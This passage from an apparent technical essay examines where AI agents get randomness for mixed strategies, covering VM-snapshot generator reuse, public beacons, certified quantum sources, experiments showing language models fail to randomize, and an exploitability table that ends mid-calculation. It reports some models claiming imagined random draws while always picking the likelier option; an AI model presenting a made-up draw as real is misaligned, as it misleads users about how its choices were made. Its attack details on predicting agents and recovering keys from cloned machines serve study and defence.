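Python's secrets module gets every number from the operating system's random number generator. Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, describe such a generator as a stack of layers. The bottom layer consists of physical events that are hard to predict, such as small variations in temperature, drift in the computer's clock, mouse movements and the arrival times of network packets. A program above it measures these events, extracts random bits and keeps them in a pool, from which applications take their numbers.

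On Linux, the pool feeds a cryptographic generator that programs can read through the file /dev/urandom. Earlier outputs don't help a predictor, because nobody knows a practical way to work out the generator's state from them. The predictor would have to copy the state from the machine's memory and use it before enough fresh input arrived. An ordinary opponent can't do this, but the company that runs the machine can.

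Every layer above the physical events keeps its randomness in memory, and memory is easy to copy. Cloud companies run most programs in virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and can save a complete copy of one, called a snapshot. If they start two machines from the same snapshot, both begin with the same stored randomness.

Ristenpart and Yilek showed that this could break real software. They took a snapshot of a virtual machine with Firefox open, then restored it twice, visiting a different secure website each time. In all three trials, the browser sent both sites the same secret, from which the encryption keys are derived. The secrets differed if the user first moved the mouse by about 100 pixels, because Firefox mixed mouse events into its generator.

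The Apache web server had a similar problem, even though it added new data before each request. By default, that data was only the time, a process number and part of the server's working memory, and all three could be the same after two restarts. With one brand of virtual machine, all ten pairs of runs that the experimenters compared reused random values. Synchronising the clock didn't prevent this, because the server began answering requests before the machine had corrected its clock. The repeated values were enough to calculate the server's private signing key.

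An agent's code tool can have the same weakness. AWS's *Working with snapshots* describes a service, Lambda MicroVMs, that loads an application once, takes a snapshot and starts every new machine from it. Any seed created before the snapshot is the same on every machine. Suppose a Python program loads the random module before the snapshot, and fifty copies of an agent each get a new machine and play one round. All fifty receive the same first number and play the same side, so an opponent who sees the first round can win the other 49.

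A snapshot could therefore produce the same repetition that *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports in its sandbox. The paper's results don't distinguish a snapshot from a deliberately set seed.

In a blog post, AWS engineer Marc Brooker (2022) wrote that machines using a hardware generator, such as the processor's rdrand instruction, have no problem, while software generators produce the same stream in every clone unless somebody intervenes. An older edition of the documentation for Firecracker, the program AWS uses for these lightweight machines, described it as insecure to resume the same saved state more than once without a strong way to ensure that anything meant to be unique stays unique.

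The protection has since improved. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones*, in a copy from December 2024, explains that Linux mixes timer readings and any available processor randomness into the numbers it gives out, so two clones don't get identical numbers from /dev/urandom. The document doesn't settle whether the numbers differ enough to be secure just after a restart.

Linux can also detect that it is running in a clone. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a 128-bit random identifier that changes whenever somebody clones a machine or restores it to an earlier state. Linux has supported the identifier on many systems since version 5.18. When the identifier changes, Linux mixes the new value into its generator and reseeds at once. There is a short gap between the restart and the reseeding, and version 6.8 added a signal to notify programs when it ends.

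A comment in the Linux code, which Firecracker reproduces, describes the identifier as "unique, not secret". It makes clones differ, but the company running the machines knows its value. If that company also has the snapshot, it can predict the next number unless the generator receives other fresh input, such as the processor's own randomness.

These measures protect only the operating system's generator. Linux Plumbers Conference's *#snapsafe* (2022), the outline of a talk for Linux developers, notes that every other generator is still identical after a machine is cloned. Firecracker's developers know of no general fix for programs that keep their own store of randomness, and they advise against using such programs before the snapshot. AWS tells developers to create random values after the machine has started and to use libraries that read from the operating system, such as Python's `secrets`.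 An agent's transcript looks much the same whether a number came from `secrets` or `random`, but in a cloned machine only a number from `secrets` is likely to be new.

Ristenpart and Yilek also propose a way to limit the damage when random numbers do repeat. Before using a random value R, the program combines it with data d about the current task, using a standard keyed hash function called HMAC:

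R′ = HMAC(R, d)

If R repeats but d differs, the results look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know R. A tool could use the request's identifier as d, so the fifty cloned agents would no longer all play the same side. Someone who knows both R and the identifier could still compute every move.

### Public beacons

A beacon publishes random numbers on a schedule for everyone to read. NIST's beacon publishes 512 random bits every minute, with a time stamp and a digital signature, and links each release to the previous ones so that readers can detect later changes. NIST has each number before publishing it, so users have to trust NIST not to misuse it.

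The drand network reduces this reliance on one organisation. Each member holds part of a secret key. In every round, a large enough group of members signs a message that includes the round number. The network then combines their partial signatures and hashes the result to get the random number. Only one valid signature exists for each message, so a member can't steer the outcome by changing its contribution. In effect, the network is a pseudorandom generator whose seed no single member has. But a group large enough to sign could secretly compute future numbers together.

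In Ristenpart and Yilek's terms, a beacon's numbers are "exposed", meaning that attackers later learn them. An encryption key made from them would be insecure because it has to stay secret after its creation, but a move in matching pennies only has to stay secret until the opponent has bet.

An agent could announce that it will play heads if the last bit of the public random number released at 12:05 is 0. An opponent who must bet by 12:04 has to guess, and anyone can check afterwards that the agent followed its rule. This is useful to a tax authority that wants to prove it chose its audits fairly. But if the agent reads the latest number when it moves at 12:05:20, the opponent may have read the same number several seconds earlier.

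The beacon also gives every user the same number. Fifty agents with the same rule would all make the same move, and an agent that plays every ten seconds would repeat its move until the beacon's next number a minute later. Each agent can avoid both problems by combining the beacon's number with its own secret and the round number. The choice is then hidden only from people who lack that secret, and the agent loses the main advantage of a source that anybody can check.

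### Quantum sources and what certification covers

A basic quantum generator sends single photons at a half-silvered mirror and records whether each passes through or bounces off. According to standard quantum mechanics, nothing that exists beforehand determines the outcome, so even someone with a perfect copy of the device's electronic state could not compute the next bit.

However, the buyer sees only a stream of bits. A dishonest manufacturer could build a device that reads them from a stored list, and statistical tests on the output might not detect this. Certified randomness is meant to rule this out, and two experiments published in *Nature* in 2025 did so in different ways.

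A team from NIST, the University of Colorado Boulder and other institutions used a Bell test, which works like a game played by two separated stations. Each station receives a random bit as a question and must answer with a bit, without knowing the other's question. They win if their answers differ when both questions are 1, or match in any of the other three cases. Answers fixed in advance can satisfy at most three of the four cases, so they win no more than 75% of the time. Stations that measure entangled particles can win up to about 85% of the time. A score reliably above 75% therefore shows that the answers were not all fixed in advance.

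Real photon experiments exceed the limit only slightly, so each random number takes millions of trials. The team used the results to run a public beacon that issued 512 bits at a time. Over its first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded. Several parties kept linked records, so outsiders could check how the final bits were extracted from the measurements.

The certificate doesn't require the user to trust the photon source or the detectors. It does assume that the stations couldn't signal to each other during a trial, that the questions were unpredictable to the devices, and that the computers processed the data as specified.

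The other team, which included JPMorganChase and the quantum computing company Quantinuum, certified randomness from a 56-qubit quantum computer that it used over the internet. It worked in three stages:

1. The client used a small amount of existing randomness to create difficult quantum circuits and sent them to the computer.
2. The computer ran them and had to return its measurements quickly, before an ordinary computer could have simulated the circuits.
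3. Supercomputers checked a sample of the answers against the probabilities that the circuits should produce.

The team certified 71,313 bits of entropy. This result depends on stronger assumptions than the Bell test does, because it covers only a restricted class of attackers and requires the circuits to be hard to simulate. A faster simulation method could weaken the certificate.

Neither certificate makes the bits private. The quantum computer's operator sees every measurement it sends back, and the beacon publishes its numbers. Once an agent's tool has fetched such a number, anyone who has the model's weights and can read the context can use it like any other number there.

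### Before and after the draw

For each source, the people who can compute a number in advance are different from those who can read it afterwards.

| Source | Who can compute the number before the draw | Who can know it after the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Python's random, with a seed from the operating system | Anyone with the generator's state or enough earlier outputs | Anyone with the context, the tool log or a later copy of the state |
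| Python's random, with a seed the model writes | A seed holder, and a weights holder who guesses the seed | Anyone who sees the code |
| The operating system's generator | Someone with a current copy of its state, until fresh input arrives | Anyone with the context or the tool log |
| A public beacon | NIST for its own beacon, or a large enough group of drand members | Everybody |
| A certified quantum source | Nobody, if the certificate's assumptions hold | The operator and anyone with the context or the tool log, or everybody if it is a beacon |

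In the middle column, the model's weights and the sampler's seed help a predictor only when the model writes the tool's seed. Otherwise they determine only the model's own tokens. Once the tool has returned its number, a predictor who has both can add that number from the log to the context and replay the rest of the run, apart from differences caused by serving noise.

A log can therefore help an auditor without helping an opponent, as long as the opponent has already bet. The risk is between the draw and the move. If an agent draws a number at the start of a task and then reasons for two minutes, anyone who can read the log has two minutes to act on that number. Fetching a hundred numbers at once saves time but increases the risk, because the other 99 are already in the context after the first move.

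### Verbalized rejection sampling

One published method splits the randomness between a program and the model. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, call it verbalized rejection sampling. It adapts a standard technique for turning samples from one distribution into samples from another:

1. A program proposes a 0 or a 1, each half the time.
2. The prompt shows the model the proposed value, the probabilities it came from and the target probabilities, and the model decides whether to accept the value.
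3. If the model rejects it, the program proposes another, and so on until the model accepts one.

Let P(x) be the target probability of a value and Q(x) the probability that the program proposes it. The model should accept with probability

A(x) = P(x) / (M · Q(x))

where M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). If the target is 75% ones, M is 1.5, so the model should accept every 1 and a third of the 0s. It then accepts three times as many ones as zeros, as required.

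Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 accepted values for each, and added up the differences between each target and its observed frequency. Llama 3.1 70B had a total of 19.81 when they asked it for values directly and 6.08 with the new method, so its average error fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. A perfect random generator would still total about 3 because of chance variation. The three other models also improved.

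The improvement occurs even though the model still has to accept proposals at random, and models are bad at random choices. Part of the reason is that the program's proposals supply much of the randomness, which reduces the effect of the model's errors. If Llama accepted 43% of zeros instead of 33% in the example above, the final share of zeros would be 30% instead of 25%, an error of five points rather than ten.

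One printed response shows how little randomness the model may add. With a target of 75% ones and a proposed 0, Llama correctly calculated an acceptance probability of one third. It then wrote that it needed a random number but had no way to get one, so it used 0.5 as a cutoff and rejected the 0. If it always did this, it would reject every 0 and the final answer would always be 1.

Applying that cutoff to all 101 targets would give a score of about 14, which is better than Llama's 19.81 for direct answers, even though the model's part would be deterministic. Llama's actual score of 6.08 shows that it didn't follow the cutoff consistently and that its decisions varied in a useful way.

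Xiao and colleagues also measured the model's contribution by always proposing a 1 and adjusting the target so that the correct acceptance rate ran from 0 to 1. The score was 11.86, so the new prompt helped even without random proposals. But Llama often left M out of its calculation. When the prompt told it to calculate M properly, the score rose to 18.45, almost as bad as the score from asking directly. Much of the prompt's benefit seems to have come from disrupting the model's usual behavior, and a better calculation removed that benefit. With random proposals, the same instruction raised the score only from 6.08 to 7.36.

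For a fair coin, M is 1, so a model that follows the method accepts the program's first proposal, and anyone who sees that proposal knows the choice. Xiao and colleagues mention that the program could skip the random draw and submit half the prompts with a 1 and half with a 0. The frequencies would be right, but someone who knew the order could predict every choice.

When the odds are uneven, the sampler adds uncertainty at the accept-or-reject step. With a target of 75% ones, a first proposal of 1 is always accepted, but a first proposal of 0 leaves the final answer at 50:50 because the model may accept it or wait for another. A predictor with the model's weights who sees the first proposal is therefore right 75% of the time, the same as one who sees nothing and always bets on 1. But if the predictor can skip rounds, it can bet only when the first proposal is 1 and always be right.

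Xiao and colleagues intend the method for agents that can't call tools, but their version still needs a program outside the model to make the proposals and prompt the model again after each rejection. An operator who can provide that program could use it to make the entire choice, which would give more accurate odds and prevent the model's accept-or-reject habits from affecting the result.

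## What models choose when they should be unpredictable

A random number makes an agent unpredictable only if the agent asks for it and uses it to make the choice. Foster tested whether six models do this. Three have published weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three are commercial (Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash). In one experiment, the models played a game and had to work out how to mix their moves. In the other, the prompt gave the odds and the models only had to follow them.

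### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

In the game, two players called Row and Column move at the same time. Row wants the moves to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wants them to differ. With a base prize of $100, they earn:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $100 × k, Column $100 | Row $100, Column $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $100, Column $200 | Row $200, Column $100 |

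The multiplier k was 2, 4 or 8, so Row's largest prize ranged from $200 to $800. The money was hypothetical, and changing the base prize to $10 or $1,000 made little difference.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Here it requires each player to choose odds that leave the other with no better move. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects to earn

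Left: 100p + 200(1 − p)
Right: 200p + 100(1 − p)

These are equal only when p is one half. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects to earn

Top: 100kq + 100(1 − q)
Bottom: 100q + 200(1 − q)

These are equal when q = 1/k. As Row's prize grows, Row should therefore keep playing 50:50, while Column should play Left less often, going from half the time when k is 2 to a quarter when k is 4 and an eighth when k is 8. Row may be tempted to play Top more often as the prize grows, but a Column player who expects this can play Right and collect $200.

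Foster labeled the moves with neutral letters, such as J and F, and wrote 12 versions of each prompt, varying the letters and their order. Every reply came from a fresh conversation. He collected 40 replies per version from each open-weight model and 10 from each commercial one. He didn't mention equilibrium in the prompts or tell the models to randomize.

### Choices without a tool

With reasoning on, all six models tried for the large prize. When k was 8, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies as Row, compared with 96% for human subjects in the 2001 experiment that the game comes from. A Column player who always played Right against these models would earn almost $200 a round, while the equilibrium payoff is $150.

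The models differed more when they played as Column. When k was 4 or 8, Gemini never played Left, and Qwen3.8 played it in about 2% of replies. Nemotron played Left almost half the time because it took whichever move the prompt listed first in 95.5% of its Column replies. Gemma 4 and Haiku came close to the target odds. When k was 8, the target was 12.5%, and they played Left in 14.7% and 16.7% of replies, respectively. Both could give either move in response to the same prompt.

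They don't seem to have randomized on purpose, however. Foster read 48 replies from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku. In every reply, the model worked on the equilibrium odds, nearly always correctly, and then argued for a single move. As Column, Gemma 4 and Haiku chose Right because it had the larger equilibrium probability, or Left because both moves had the same expected payoff and Left gave the two players more in total. Their argument varied from run to run, so the uncertainty came from the sampler. In one reply as Row, Gemma 4 noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

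Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium odds, a model loses nothing by picking one move, because both moves earn the same on average. But an opponent who can predict the pick can exploit it, and giving the same prompt to the same model is one way to predict it.

Recognizing the game didn't help either. When k was 8 and the base prize was $100, the names of Goeree and Holt, the economists behind the 2001 experiment, appeared in 27% of the summaries of Gemini's reasoning as Row. Gemini still played Top in 98.9% of all its replies in that role.

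### Why an average near one half is not mixing

When k is 2, both players should play 50:50. As Row, every model chose Top between 48.9% and 50.3% of the time overall, but this even split came almost entirely from Foster's reordering of the prompts. The models nearly always took whichever move was listed first. Gemma 4 always did, Qwen3.8 did in 1,432 of 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438, and each of the commercial models in at least 348 of 360.

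A better test is to send the same prompt twice. Two independent coin flips agree half the time, but Foster found that two replies to the same prompt agreed 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. An operator who runs many copies of an agent on one prompt would therefore get the same move from nearly all of them.

Turning reasoning off made the replies more varied, but mostly because the models followed other habits, such as favoring a move for its list position or letter label. Gemma 4 chose the first-listed move 78% of the time. Qwen3.8 chose a move 29 percentage points less often when it was labeled J than when it was labeled F, and Nemotron chose a move 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W.

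Foster could also vary the temperature of the open-weight models in this mode. Raising it from 0.25 to 1.25 increased Qwen3.8's average share of the less common reply to a prompt from 9% to 31%. At 1.5, about 15% of its answers were invalid, so the temperature could not usefully go much higher. Gemma 4's share rose only from 1.5% to 7%, even at a temperature of 1.5. Higher temperatures also push every choice towards 50:50, which is wrong for a Column player who should play Left an eighth of the time.

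### When the prompt states the odds

The game doesn't show whether a model chose the wrong odds or couldn't follow the right ones. The other task has no opponent or prizes. In a typical prompt, the model is told to choose J with probability 1/3 and F with probability 2/3. The task used nine probabilities for the named letter, from 1/100 to 99/100. The table shows the results with reasoning on and no tool.

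| Model | Named letter's share at one half | When listed first | When listed second | Less likely letter chosen at unequal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63% | 67% | 58% | 0 of 960 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 77% | 92% | 6 of 960 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% | 35% | 67% | 0 of 960 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70% | 45% | 95% | 0 of 3,840 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 77% | 75% | 78% | 0 of 3,840 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 90% | 84% | 95% | 46 of 3,840 |

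Haiku and Gemini never chose the less likely letter, although a model that followed the odds would have chosen it about 166 times in 960, or 666 times in 3,840. When the prompt asks for 2 to 1 odds, always guessing the likelier letter should be right two-thirds of the time, but for these models it was right every time. This habit also explains most of the models' average error of 16 to 19 points from the stated odds. A model that always chose the likelier letter but split the 50:50 case perfectly would miss by 15.4 points.

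When the two letters are supposed to be equally likely, a model's choice depends on its other habits. Gemini chose one letter 51% of the time overall, but the rate was 35% with the letters in one order and 67% in the other. Someone who knew the order could predict its choice correctly about two-thirds of the time.

Reasoning made the problem worse. Qwen3.8 missed the target odds by 9 points on average when it answered immediately and by 18 when it reasoned first. In 68% of its reasoning replies, it wrote that it couldn't produce a random outcome. Gemma 4 often reported the result of an imagined draw instead, such as a number it had supposedly rolled. Foster's keyword search found a phrase of this kind in 64.5% of its replies. At least 2,300 of those replies were to prompts with unequal odds, and none of these ended with the less likely letter.

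Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) studied language models' coin flips. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. The models answered "0" almost every time when the requested probability was just below one half, and switched to "1" when it was just above. Setting the temperature of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum of 2 made essentially no difference.

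A tiny change in the odds reversed even a strong preference for a word. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time when the prompt set the odds at 50:50, but never in 100 attempts when the prompt lowered the probability of "sun" to 49%.

Yang and Zhang also tried a practical problem in which the prompt didn't state the odds. A fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well, and counts from earlier fragments implied that the model should assign it to gene A 40% of the time. Five models worked out the 40% but almost never chose gene A. A predictor that can work out the right odds can therefore also predict the model's answer.

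### Where the single answer comes from

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, looked for the cause in the token probabilities. They mainly tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When they asked it for a single draw from a 70:30 distribution, it gave the more likely answer in all 200 calls, even though it correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution.

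Repeating odds stated in the prompt is easy, so the opinion survey results are better evidence that the model can estimate a distribution more accurately than its choices reproduce it. GPT-4o's direct estimate of how Americans had answered a question was, on average, 0.22 from the real distribution in total variation distance. When it instead answered as 100 different people, one at a time, the distance was 0.46. In a separate test, 57% of the simulated people never changed their answer when asked the same question 50 times.

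The logits explain why temperature helps so little. For some of the stated odds, the gap between GPT-4o's two most likely tokens was more than 14. Getting 70:30 odds from a gap of 14 requires a temperature T such that

14 / T = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

which makes T about 17. The most OpenAI allows is 2, and at that setting the second token would still come up less than once in a thousand draws.

Most of this gap probably comes from the training that turns a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant that follows instructions. On a fair coin task, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was 5 points away from 50:50, and the instruction-tuned version was 41 points away. Averaged over five tasks, the tuned model did worse than its base in all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared. Across the copies of OLMo-2 released after each training stage, the average distance from the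 target rose from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44. Further training on code, without instructions, did not cause a similar decline in a Qwen model.

In the most direct test, Jang and colleagues changed only the weights. They took the difference between a base model's weights and those of its instruction-tuned version, and added it to the base model in steps. The Qwen model's distance from the target rose from 0.20 with none of the difference added to 0.46 with all of it, and to 0.52 with 125%. This is strong evidence that instruction tuning makes the problem worse, at least in models of this size. Instruction tuning isn't the only cause, because the base models also failed when there were five options with unequal odds.

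Reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer may contribute to the decline, as Yang and Zhang suspected, but it can't be necessary. The Mistral model in the comparison did much worse than its base even though, according to its public description, it had been tuned on example answers without a reinforcement learning stage.

Step-by-step reasoning can help a model match stated odds, so Jang and colleagues go too far in concluding that it can't fix the failure. They had the model generate a single random number and apply a rule to it, but 78% of the numbers GPT-4o picked between 1 and 100 were 42. String Seed of Thought, which spreads the choice over many characters, brought the same model much closer to the stated odds.

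*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) offers a different explanation, but it applies mainly to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet three large models cooperated in every round when they answered without reasoning. In the smaller Llama-3-8B, adjusting a pattern of internal activity moved the probability of cooperating between 0 and 0.93. The effect depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", and the large models no longer cooperated in every round when the labels were "Circle" and "Square". Adjusting the same pattern didn't reliably control play in matching pennies, so it doesn't explain why models fail to randomize there.

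### Choosing with a record of past choices

An agent in a long game can usually see its own earlier moves. To test whether this helps, Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row under the same stated odds, with a list of its previous choices in the prompt. When the stated odds were one half, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49% and 55% of the time. But they did so by switching letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time, whereas a fair coin would switch about half the time.

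The models seem to have treated the stated odds as a quota for the whole list, whereas in independent draws earlier choices don't affect later ones. If the record shows three Js and two Fs, choosing F restores the balance. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while fair coin flips would produce that split in about 12 of 48. When the named letter had a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with about 12 expected from independent draws.

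The list therefore corrected the frequencies but made the next choice easy to predict. Without it, Haiku chose the named letter 63% of the time at one half, so someone who knew only that figure could be right 63% of the time. With it, an observer who saw one move could predict the other letter next and be right at least 80% of the time against any of the five models. A test that only counted letters would have recorded an improvement. The sixth model, Nemotron, switched in 41% of decisions and still favoured the named letter 65% of the time.

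The same correction appears when a model gives several answers in one reply. When Yang and Zhang asked for two independent answers with "1" at 49%, the models answered "0" and then usually "1", so that one of the two answers was "1". When the probability of "1" was just above 50%, they answered "1" and then "0". After ten answers the average was much closer to the requested odds, but even the tenth answer depended on the earlier ones.

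Lekeas and Stamatopoulos observed how this can hurt a player in a game. Their models played 50 rounds of ordinary matching pennies, with the history in the prompt and a note that the equilibrium was 50:50. The three larger models played each side about equally often by alternating. Foster summarizes this study as finding nearly pure play, but that fits only the smallest model. At a temperature of zero, two copies of Llama-3-70B alternated in step, so the player who wanted to match won all 50 rounds. The other player kept alternating even though its prompt included the instruction to mismatch and every earlier loss. Both players chose each side exactly half the time, so they were in perfect equilibrium by the study's main measure.

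### With a random number on offer

Foster's tool supplies the missing randomness and works almost perfectly when the prompt states the odds. Four models requested a number for every decision, and the other two did so more than 99% of the time. The remaining average errors of 1 to 3 points were about what chance alone would produce in samples of those sizes.

The models also nearly always applied the number in the same way, choosing the named letter if the number was below that letter's stated probability. The main exception was Gemma 4 at 50:50, which did the opposite in 201 of 480 decisions. Someone who saw the number and assumed the usual rule would have predicted only 58% of these decisions correctly. But if Gemma 4 assigned low numbers to whichever letter came first in the prompt, anyone who also saw the prompt could work out the rule.

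In the game, the prompt did not tell the models to randomize, and they had to decide whether to use the tool. The table shows how often they requested a number, how often they played Top when k was 8, and how much an opponent could gain over its equilibrium earnings.

| Model | Requested a number, k = 2 | Requested a number, k = 4 or 8 | Played Top as Row, k = 8, without and with tool | Opponent's gain, without and with tool |
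|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95%, 55% | 25.8%, −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99% | 85% | 98%, 58% | 23.6%, 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 96% | 62% | 99%, 74% | 21.5%, 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 62% | 99%, 78% | 15.9%, 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 7% | 100%, 99% | 24.1%, 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 94% | 97%, 53% | 56.2%, 13.7% |

To estimate the gains, Foster used half of the replies to each prompt to pick the opponent's best move and the other half to measure what that move earned. For the commercial models, the opponent learned from only five replies per prompt, so it didn't need the model's weights or a long record of its replies. With the tool available, the gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero, but the opponent still gained about 4% to 14% against the other four models.

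An opponent who can see the prizes can predict when Gemma 4 will randomize, though not the random number itself. Gemma 4 requested a number in 2,829 of 2,880 decisions when k was 2, but in only 21 of 1,440 as Row when k was 8. It seems to have used the tool to break ties, and so rarely used it once a large prize made Top look better. An opponent could gain 11% on average, but almost nothing when k was 2. When k was 8 and Gemma 4 was Row, a Column player who always chose Right would have earned about $199 a round instead of $150, a gain of 33%.

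Requesting a random number isn't enough if the model doesn't use it properly. As Column with k at 4, Gemini requested one in 287 of 360 decisions, but having the number in context had little effect on its choices. If it had played Left a quarter of the time in just those decisions, it would have done so about 72 times. It played Left 13 times in all 360.

Nemotron's problem was the odds it chose. It used the tool in 94% of decisions with large prizes, but as Column with k at 8 it played Left 31% of the time instead of the equilibrium 12.5%. This made it harder to guess, since always guessing Right would have been correct 69% of the time instead of 87.5%. But it was also more costly, because playing Left more often gave Row more chances at $800. A Row player who always chose Top would have earned about $314 a round, compared with $187.50 in equilibrium. In a game with unequal prizes, being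 hard to guess therefore doesn't guarantee that the opponent gains nothing.

An earlier experiment in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tested whether five models would choose to randomize when they didn't have to generate the random numbers themselves. Each player had seven horses of different speeds and secretly entered one in each round, using every horse once. The faster horse won the round. According to Yang's calculations, picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before every round, the program privately offered the model a randomly chosen horse, which the model could accept or ignore.

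The weaker models mostly ignored the offer, even when the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium. One of them, ByteDance's Doubao, kept playing its fastest horses early. Stronger models often accepted the random horse when the prompt gave them this hint and their opponent was also strong. Against weak opponents they went back to choosing for themselves, which makes sense if the opponent is predictable, but a cleverer opponent could exploit it. Each pair played only ten tournaments, so the differences between individual models are uncertain. But Yang's results agree with Foster's on the main point, that offering a model randomness is less reliable than telling the model to use it.

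Foster recommends that an operator who knows the right odds state them in the prompt and supply the tool. The models that often skipped the tool in the game used it almost every time when the prompt gave them odds to follow. If the operator leaves the odds to the model, checking how often it makes each choice can reveal a problem but won't correct it.

### Training a model to follow the odds

Developers could also train a model so that its token probabilities match the odds it is asked for. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) did this with 12 models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. The training prompts were requests for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given centre and width.

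One version of the training trains the model on the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the permitted answers are 10, 11 and 20, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is one token. The first digit should be "1" half the time and "2" half the time. After a "1", the next digit should be "0" with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and "1" with probability 0.6. The other version trains the model on many answers drawn from the distribution. It worked about as well but needed roughly ten times as many training steps.

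Baldelli and colleagues trained models on 24 kinds of distribution and tested them on 12 others, including the yes-or-no choice that matching pennies requires. Both versions reduced the sampling error by a median factor of two to four. The effect also carried over to requests with no stated distribution, such as naming a random city or animal. With the first version, the share of distinct answers from Qwen3-14B rose from 11% to 49%.

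However, training lowered most of the models' scores on a combined test of general ability, and the clearest losses were in arithmetic. Baldelli and colleagues turned off reasoning during training, which may have encouraged the models to give short answers to problems that need several steps. They also didn't test the models in games, so it isn't known whether a trained model would choose to randomize against an opponent.

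Even with perfect training, the sampler would still make the draw, so training wouldn't protect the agent from someone who has the seed. The trained odds also hold only at the temperature used in training. At a temperature of 0.5, a model trained to choose at 70:30 would choose at about 84:16. Baldelli and colleagues say that an ordinary random number generator is exact and needs fewer resources when someone can write down the distribution. They recommend training for tasks where nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

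## How well each predictor does against each source

Take a single round of matching pennies and change only how the agent picks its side. The predictor must bet before the agent starts its turn, so it can't read a string or a tool's number as it appears. Every request gets a fresh seed, which an outside observer has no way to learn. The agent picks in one of six ways:

- It answers in a single token, with the 80:20 lean towards heads from the earlier examples. Foster's models favoured one letter by anything from 51% to 90% when he asked for even odds, so 80% isn't unusual.
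- It adds up the character codes of a random identifier in its prompt and plays heads if the total is even.
- It writes its own 25-token string, without reasoning first, and does the same sum.
- It calls Python's random module, which somebody has seeded with a secret number.
- It calls the operating system's generator.
- It uses the next number from a public beacon, which comes out after the bet.

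Each cell lists what the predictor can reproduce and the predictor's guessing probability. "Measured" means the figure follows from experimental results, and "assumed" means it follows from the set-up.

| Source of the move | Outside observer | Weights holder | Seed holder | Full replayer | Full replayer with the tool's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The lean: 0.8, assumed | The odds: 0.8, assumed | The token, barring rounding: 0.99, measured | The token: 1, assumed | The token: 1, assumed |
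| Computed from the prompt | Nothing: 0.5, assumed | The whole sum: 1, assumed | The whole sum: 1, assumed | The whole sum: 1, assumed | The whole sum: 1, assumed |
| Computed from a sampled string | Nothing useful: about 0.5, measured | The odds of each string: about 0.5, assumed | The string in 60% of rounds: 0.8, assumed | The string: 1, assumed | The string: 1, assumed |
| Seeded software generator | Nothing: 0.5, assumed | The tool call, not the number: 0.5, assumed | The tool call, not the number: 0.5, assumed | The tool call, not the number: 0.5, assumed | The number: 1, assumed |
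| Operating-system entropy | Nothing: 0.5, assumed | The tool call, not the number: 0.5, assumed | The tool call, not the number: 0.5, assumed | The tool call, not the number: 0.5, assumed | The number, until fresh input arrives: 1, then 0.5, assumed |
| Beacon | Nothing: 0.5, assumed | The tool call, not the number: 0.5, assumed | The tool call, not the number: 0.5, assumed | The tool call, not the number: 0.5, assumed | The number, if the predictor holds what the beacon's operator holds: 1, assumed |

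The 0.99 is the earlier replay estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, adjusted from a 50:50 choice to an 80:20 one. The seed holder should predict the 80:20 choice wrongly about 1.3% of the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on different software, the error rate is about 11%, so a careless seed holder might score only 0.89.

The measured 0.5 in the string row is based on DeepSeek-R1's nearly even coin tosses. For the weights holder's 0.5 in the same row, the model is assumed to have no favourite string. In the row for choices computed from the prompt, the arithmetic is assumed to be correct.

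The three tool rows also assume that the model doesn't write the tool's seed itself. A weights holder scores close to 1 in the bottom four rows if it may wait until the string or number is in the context. With the same wait, an outside observer that knows the agent's rule also scores close to 1 in the beacon's row.

### How parity magnifies replay errors

The seed holder scores 0.99 against a direct answer and only 0.8 against the string, although it uses the same seed and the same slightly imperfect copy of the model. Suppose each token has an independent 98% chance of matching, which is roughly the rate that Karvonen and colleagues measured. All 25 tokens then match with probability

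0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60

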